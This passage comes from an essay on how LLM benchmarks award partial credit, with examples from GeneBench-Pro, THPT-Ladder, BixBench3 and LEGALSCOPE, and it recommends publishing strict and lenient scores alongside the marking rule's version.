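The difficult responses were those where the grader found no committed answer or disagreed with a simpler program. Half-marked answers are likely to resemble these more than the random ones, so the 6% error rate is more relevant to an audit of partial credit. At that rate, a model sorting 45 half-marked answers by cause would misjudge about three. Those errors would hardly matter if nearly all the answers had the same cause, but they could change the result of a close comparison between two systems. Of the four key checks that people did not confirm, two were errors and two remained unresolved.

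Agreement between two language models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because the models may make the same mistake. Berriche and colleagues found the lowest agreement on a true-or-false task, where their main grader had instructions for answers given as letters. They corrected this before calculating the scores.

Software also can't determine what a question was supposed to measure. Berriche and colleagues list several decisions that need an outside justification, such as whether naming a related group of attackers deserves partial credit and which names count as equivalent. When they applied one set of choices to all eight benchmarks, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. For the alignment task, a program can report that a score lies between 0 and 0.90, but someone who knows how people will use the answers has to decide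 whether the right chromosome with a position from another assembly counts as correct.

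## What should replace the half mark?

No single number can replace the half mark, because answers receive it for different reasons that need different remedies. If the question is incomplete, or the key is wrong or omits a correct answer, the benchmark needs repair. Partial credit is appropriate only when the system itself falls short, and the amount should depend on how much an incomplete answer is worth to the people who use the results.

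### Repairs before partial credit

In *GeneBench-Pro*, Li and Ho (2026) describe repairs of this kind to an OpenAI benchmark of 129 problems in genomics and related fields. For each problem, an AI agent must calculate one or more quantities from simulated data. In response to outside experts' reviews of 84 candidate problems, Li and Ho reworded questions, changed data, corrected reference answers and withdrew two problems. The table lists three of their repairs and what each would mean for GeneTuring's DNA alignment task.

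| Cause | Fault in GeneBench-Pro | Repair | Equivalent for DNA alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete question | The prompt did not determine which of several analyses to use | Define the quantity precisely | Ask for the position in hg38 |
| Several correct answers | The grader accepted only one of two sound ways to estimate ancestry | Accept both | Accept a correct position in any assembly |
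| Wrong key | The reference program used the wrong type of regression | Correct the program | Correct any location that does not contain the sequence |

Completing the question is usually the simplest fix, although for DNA alignment the systems would also need a way to search hg38. A fuller question may give away part of the solution, but naming the assembly gives away very little. Li and Ho keep their prompts short because an agent that receives the whole method only has to carry it out.

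Accepting every correct answer suits questions that are deliberately open. For DNA alignment, the key could list the position in each major assembly. A better grader would fetch the DNA at the location in the response and compare it with the sequence in the question. It would accept positions in new assemblies and second copies of a repeated sequence without needing a longer key. It would also reject an invented position, because a stretch of 100 or more bases is extremely unlikely to match by chance.

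After these repairs, partial credit is still useful for partly correct answers, such as a list with three of a gene's five aliases. The benchmark's makers have to decide how much credit to give such answers.

### What an incomplete answer is worth

One way to value an answer is by its information, meaning how far it narrows down the possibilities. One bit halves them, so identifying one of *N* equally likely possibilities takes log₂ *N* bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion positions on 24 different chromosomes. Naming the right chromosome therefore provides

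log₂ 24 / log₂ 3,100,000,000 = 4.6/31.5 = 0.15,

or about 15%, of the information in an exact starting position. The end position adds nothing, because the question already contains the whole sequence and so reveals its length.

By this measure, the chromosome alone is worth 0.15 of a mark, but many of the half-marked answers probably contained much more information. If a position is exactly right in one of three assemblies and the reader doesn't know which, three possibilities remain. That leaves log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of uncertainty, so the answer has provided about 95% of the information, and half a mark is too low. An invented position on the right chromosome provides at most 15%, and only to a reader who knows to ignore the position, so half a mark is too high.

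The calculation assumes that all possibilities start out equally likely. This can't be exactly true of both chromosomes and positions, because a randomly chosen position is more likely to lie on a long chromosome. If all positions are equally likely, naming chromosome 1, the longest, provides 3.6 bits, and naming chromosome 21, the shortest, provides 6.0. The average is about 4.4 bits, or 14%, so the correction is small here.

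In other tasks the starting assumption matters more. If a person could have been born on any day in a given century, the year alone provides 44% of the information in the full date. If the question narrows the birth to one decade, the year provides only 28%.

Valuing answers by information also assumes that a reader can tell which parts of an answer are true. Research on image recognition deals with this by limiting errors separately. Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Hedging Your Bets*, designed a classifier that can give a less specific answer, such as "dog", when it is unsure of the breed. Their method maximizes information while keeping the error rate below a fixed limit. A vague answer gets little credit, but the classifier can't raise its score by always guessing the breed, because too many errors would exceed the limit.

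The more serious assumption is that every halving of the possibilities is equally valuable. In practice, the value of an incomplete answer depends on its use. If a laboratory only wants to know whether a DNA fragment comes from the Y chromosome, an answer that gives the correct chromosome but no position deserves a full mark. The same answer is almost useless to someone who wants to inspect the surrounding DNA in a genome browser.

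*Information search with situation-specific reward functions* (Meder and Nelson, 2012) shows that this conflict also affects which information to look for. Using computer optimization, Meder and Nelson found situations where the best search for classifying accurately differed sharply from the best search for increasing the payoff.

To value answers by their use, benchmark makers must know who the users are and what they will do with the answers. Suppose a share *s* of users need only the chromosome, the others need the exact position, and a useful answer is worth the same to everyone. An answer that gets only the chromosome right is then worth *s* on average, so a half mark is right if exactly half the users need only the chromosome. Even then, the first group would want to know the share of answers with the right chromosome, and the second the share with the right position, so publishing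 both is better for this task. Benchmark makers who need one number for a macro-average can state a use and choose the weight that suits it.

Researchers would still need to repair the question under either principle. If they changed only the half mark in the alignment task, setting it to 0.15, the highest reachable score would fall from 0.50 to 0.15.

### Vietnam's marks for partial knowledge

Vietnam's school-leaving examination, for example, gives little credit for partial knowledge. *Cấu trúc định dạng đề thi kỳ thi tốt nghiệp trung học* (2024), a Ministry of Education and Training document on the format of the examination from 2025, lists the marks for questions with four true/false statements. The last column of the table, calculated from those marks, gives the average mark of a candidate who knows the number of statements shown in that row and guesses the rest.

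| Statements | Ministry's mark if this many are right | Proportional mark | Average mark if this many are known and the rest guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The fourth correct judgement earns as much as the first three together, but the scheme is less severe than it looks because candidates can guess. Someone who knows three statements has an even chance of getting the fourth right, and so earns 0.75 on average. Proportional marking would raise the average score for pure guessing from 0.31 to 0.50.

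In August 2026, Nguyen and colleagues used these marks to score language models. Their benchmark, THPT-Ladder, has 632 items from 21 official exams in 11 subjects. They tested eight models and calculated how much less each earned per true/false question than it would have with proportional marks. The table shows the results for five of the models.

| Model | Statements right (%) | Average mark per question | Withheld compared with proportional marking |
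|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3 | 0.949 | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.7 | 0.948 | 0.020 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.5 | 0.881 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.6 | 0.884 | 0.042 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 75.6 | 0.597 | 0.159 |

The weakest model, InternVL3.5-8B, loses almost four times as much as Qwen3.5-27B. The loss also depends on how the errors are grouped, which is why Claude Sonnet 5 earned a lower average mark than Qwen3.5-27B despite judging more statements correctly. Their average marks differ by only 0.003, which is too little to rank them.

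Because the ministry publishes the distribution of candidates' marks, Nguyen and colleagues could express the loss as a change in rank. On the 2025 history exam, Qwen3.5-27B was at the 77th percentile of 481,293 candidates under the official marks and would have been at the 90th with proportional marks. It probably lost more than usual on this exam, since its average loss of 0.042 points per question would come to only 0.17 points out of 10 over the four true/false questions. Percentiles are a coarse measure here, because a quarter of a point can move a candidate several percentiles.

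Nguyen and colleagues see the scheme as a way to withhold credit for knowledge that an institution can't rely on, but their own results include a counterexample. On the 2026 biology exam, Qwen3.5-27B judged 11 of 16 statements correctly. The researchers also got 11 right by giving every question the same fixed pattern of true and false answers, regardless of its content. The model had 3, 2, 3 and 3 statements right on the four questions and scored 1.75 points, while the pattern had 2, 4, 1 and 4 right and scored 2.35. A steep scale can therefore reward lucky clusters of right answers as well as thorough knowledge, and luck matters a lot on a test with only four such questions.

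### Pass marks, rubrics and pass-or-fail grading

Some recent benchmarks convert a graded score into a pass or a fail. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie et al., 2026) gave 13 models raw data from 20 published biology studies and asked them to reproduce 138 of the studies' results, such as tables of gene activity. A program compares each result with the published version and multiplies several measures of agreement to get a score. For example, a table scores 0.81 if its rows have an F1 of 0.95, its columns have an F1 of 1.00 and its numbers have an agreement of 0.85. A result passes if it scores at least 0.80, and a model's score on a task is the share of its results that pass.

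To choose the pass mark, Koch and colleagues asked experts to rate 25 results from one model, GLM 5.2, on a scale of 1 to 5. A rating of 4 or 5 meant that any differences from the published result did not change its main interpretation. The ratings agreed fairly well with the program's scores (Spearman correlation of 0.76). Results rated 4 or 5 had an average score of 0.80, which became the pass mark.

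This calibration gives the pass mark a meaning that a half mark lacks, but the average score of the acceptable results is a questionable choice. Unless those results all score the same, some will fall below the average and fail. If their scores are spread evenly around 0.80, about half would fail. A better pass mark would best separate results rated 4 or 5 from those rated lower, but finding it reliably would take more than 25 results from one model.

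The automatic comparison also has drawbacks. The prompts must prescribe the methods, because a different but valid method could produce a result that doesn't match. Small formatting errors can also lower a score substantially. Claude Opus 5 ranked seventh with 0.41, largely because it broke the required formats in three tasks, for example by renaming columns. Without those tasks, it would have ranked second with 0.455, behind GPT 5.6 Sol with 0.458. Most other models followed the formats, so the deduction is fair to someone who needs working files, but it is a poor measure of the quality of the analysis.

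Setting a pass mark also means deciding what partial answers are worth. On DNA alignment, half marks would become zeros with a pass mark of 0.80 and full marks with a pass mark of 0.50.

Legal analysis has no reference table to compare answers with, so *LEGALSCOPE* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric, which the team revised twice. Models argued for or against decisions in real Chinese court cases. A language model then gave each answer three marks from 0 to 4, for the relevance of the law it cited, its compliance with the instructions and facts, and the validity of its argument. The average of the three marks, multiplied by 25, gives a score out of 100.

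| Version | Average score | Marks of 3 or 4 (%) | Average on 200 answers that a lawyer also marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 77.3 | 79.8 | 76.8 |
| Strict version | 58.0 | 40.0 | 56.3 |
| Final version | 73.0 | 70.2 | 71.3 |
| Lawyer | | | 75.5 |

Under the checklist, strong models bunched near the full mark and the test couldn't separate them, which testers call a ceiling effect. Unlike a scoring ceiling, this effect comes from marks that are too easy to earn. The strict version removed the bunching but treated some ordinary omissions as failures to answer.

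The final version gives partial credit within limits that depend on the fault. An answer that cites no law gets 0 for citations but can still earn marks for its argument. An answer that argues the wrong side gets 0 for compliance and at most 2 for its argument.

The averages don't show that the final version is the best of the three. The checklist's average was 1.3 points from the lawyer's, and the final version's was 4.2 points away. A matching average is weak evidence anyway, because a rubric can score bad answers too high and good ones too low and still produce the right average.

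Agreement on individual answers is a better test, and the final rubric did poorly on it. Across 280 answers, its scores correlated at only 0.31 with the average marks of two lawyers, although the lawyers also disagreed with each other somewhat. On exam questions with reference answers, automatic and human marks correlated at 0.91.

The automatic marks also varied when the team repeated the marking. In five rounds on the same 200 answers, only 45% got the same compliance mark every time. The rubric's scores for single answers are therefore unreliable, although averages over many answers are more useful for comparing models.

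GeneBench-Pro gives no partial credit. A run passes only if every required answer is right, with some tolerance for numerical differences. Li and Ho argue that an agent that completes several steps but returns the wrong final answer has not automated the analysis. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026), comparing answers with known targets also avoids two problems with rubrics, whose verdicts vary with the judging model and can favor longer answers.

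Li and Ho designed the answer key so that a correct analysis can earn full marks. The key contains the result that the correct analysis gives on the available data, rather than the true values used to simulate the data. Because of random variation, even a perfect analysis might not recover those values exactly.

The main drawback, which Li and Ho acknowledge, is that a run that fails at the last step scores the same as one that fails at the first. The problems have between 3 and 13 points at which a plausible wrong choice leads to a wrong result, with a median of six. An agent that made each of six choices correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others, would pass 26% of the time, and at 0.9 it would pass 53%. A moderate improvement in single decisions can thus double the pass rate, while progress on the early steps of a problem may not raise the score.

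In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% of the time at its highest reasoning setting and failed every run on 45.7% of the problems. The pass rate can't show how close it came on those. Li and Ho ran most models ten times on each problem, which shows whether a model succeeds reliably or only occasionally, but not where the failed runs went wrong. They suggest adding separate scores for the stages of an analysis while keeping the pass rate as the main result.

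### What to publish with a score

Whatever rule a benchmark uses, some readers will need a different one, so its makers should publish enough for readers to apply their own. The most useful figures are the counts of full, partial and zero marks, the scores with partial answers worth nothing and worth a full mark, the reachable maximum and the version of the rule. These take up little space. For Qwen2.5 72B on human DNA alignment, they would be:

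> The 2023 answer key gives a half mark for the chromosome. Under that key, 45 answers earned half marks, 5 earned zero and none earned full marks, for a score of 0.45. The score would be 0 if half marks counted as zero (strict) and 0.90 if they counted as full marks (lenient). The highest score reachable when searching NCBI's general nucleotide collection is 0.50.

The entry for the reachable maximum has to include the search method, because a system that searches hg38 directly can score higher. For the same reason, printing the maximum next to the score is better than dividing the score by it. Dividing gives 0.90, which hides that the system returned no position in the expected numbering.

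Some recent papers already publish strict and lenient scores together. *When Can Text Replace Vision?* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about diagrams, uses exact matching for its main results. As a check, it re-scores the stored answers to 720 questions under two more lenient rules. One uses F1 for answers that are sets of labels, and the other accepts a set if its Jaccard index is at least 0.5. The order of the main conditions stayed the same. The paper discloses that both checks were added after the main analysis. Without such disclosure, researchers could try several rules and present the most favourable one as their original choice.

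*Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026), a study of agents that write database queries, reports what share of the answers marked correct were not exact matches, and estimates accuracy after correcting for a lenient grader. In one set-up, this correction lowered two models' scores by 5.0 and 4.7 points. The least certain estimate, 18.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 in another set-up, relies on a correction rate measured with a different model and set-up. According to the paper, this estimate indicates only the direction of the change.

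Releasing the mark for each question is even more useful, because readers can then calculate summaries that the paper doesn't include. Pall did this for IndiaFinBench and also counted how many questions help to separate the models. All twelve models got the same result on 148 of the 406 questions, so those questions didn't affect the ranking. A reader who knows only the total would overestimate the evidence for a small lead.

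The version of the rule matters most when a benchmark changes. If only the key or the scoring rule has changed, the benchmark's makers can re-mark older systems' stored responses. If they have changed the questions, the tools or the prompt's description of the marking, the older systems might have answered differently, so a fair comparison needs new runs. Where neither is possible, the old and new scores belong in separate tables. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better system or more lenient marking, as with GenomAgent's similarity score.

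LegalScope shows how easily versions get mixed, even within one paper. Han and colleagues re-scored compliance under their latest rubric but kept many other marks and all the lawyers' ratings from before that change. The exam answers also predate repairs to some questions and reference texts. The paper discloses all this, so readers know that some of the disagreement between the automatic marks and the lawyers' ratings may come from different versions of the rubric.
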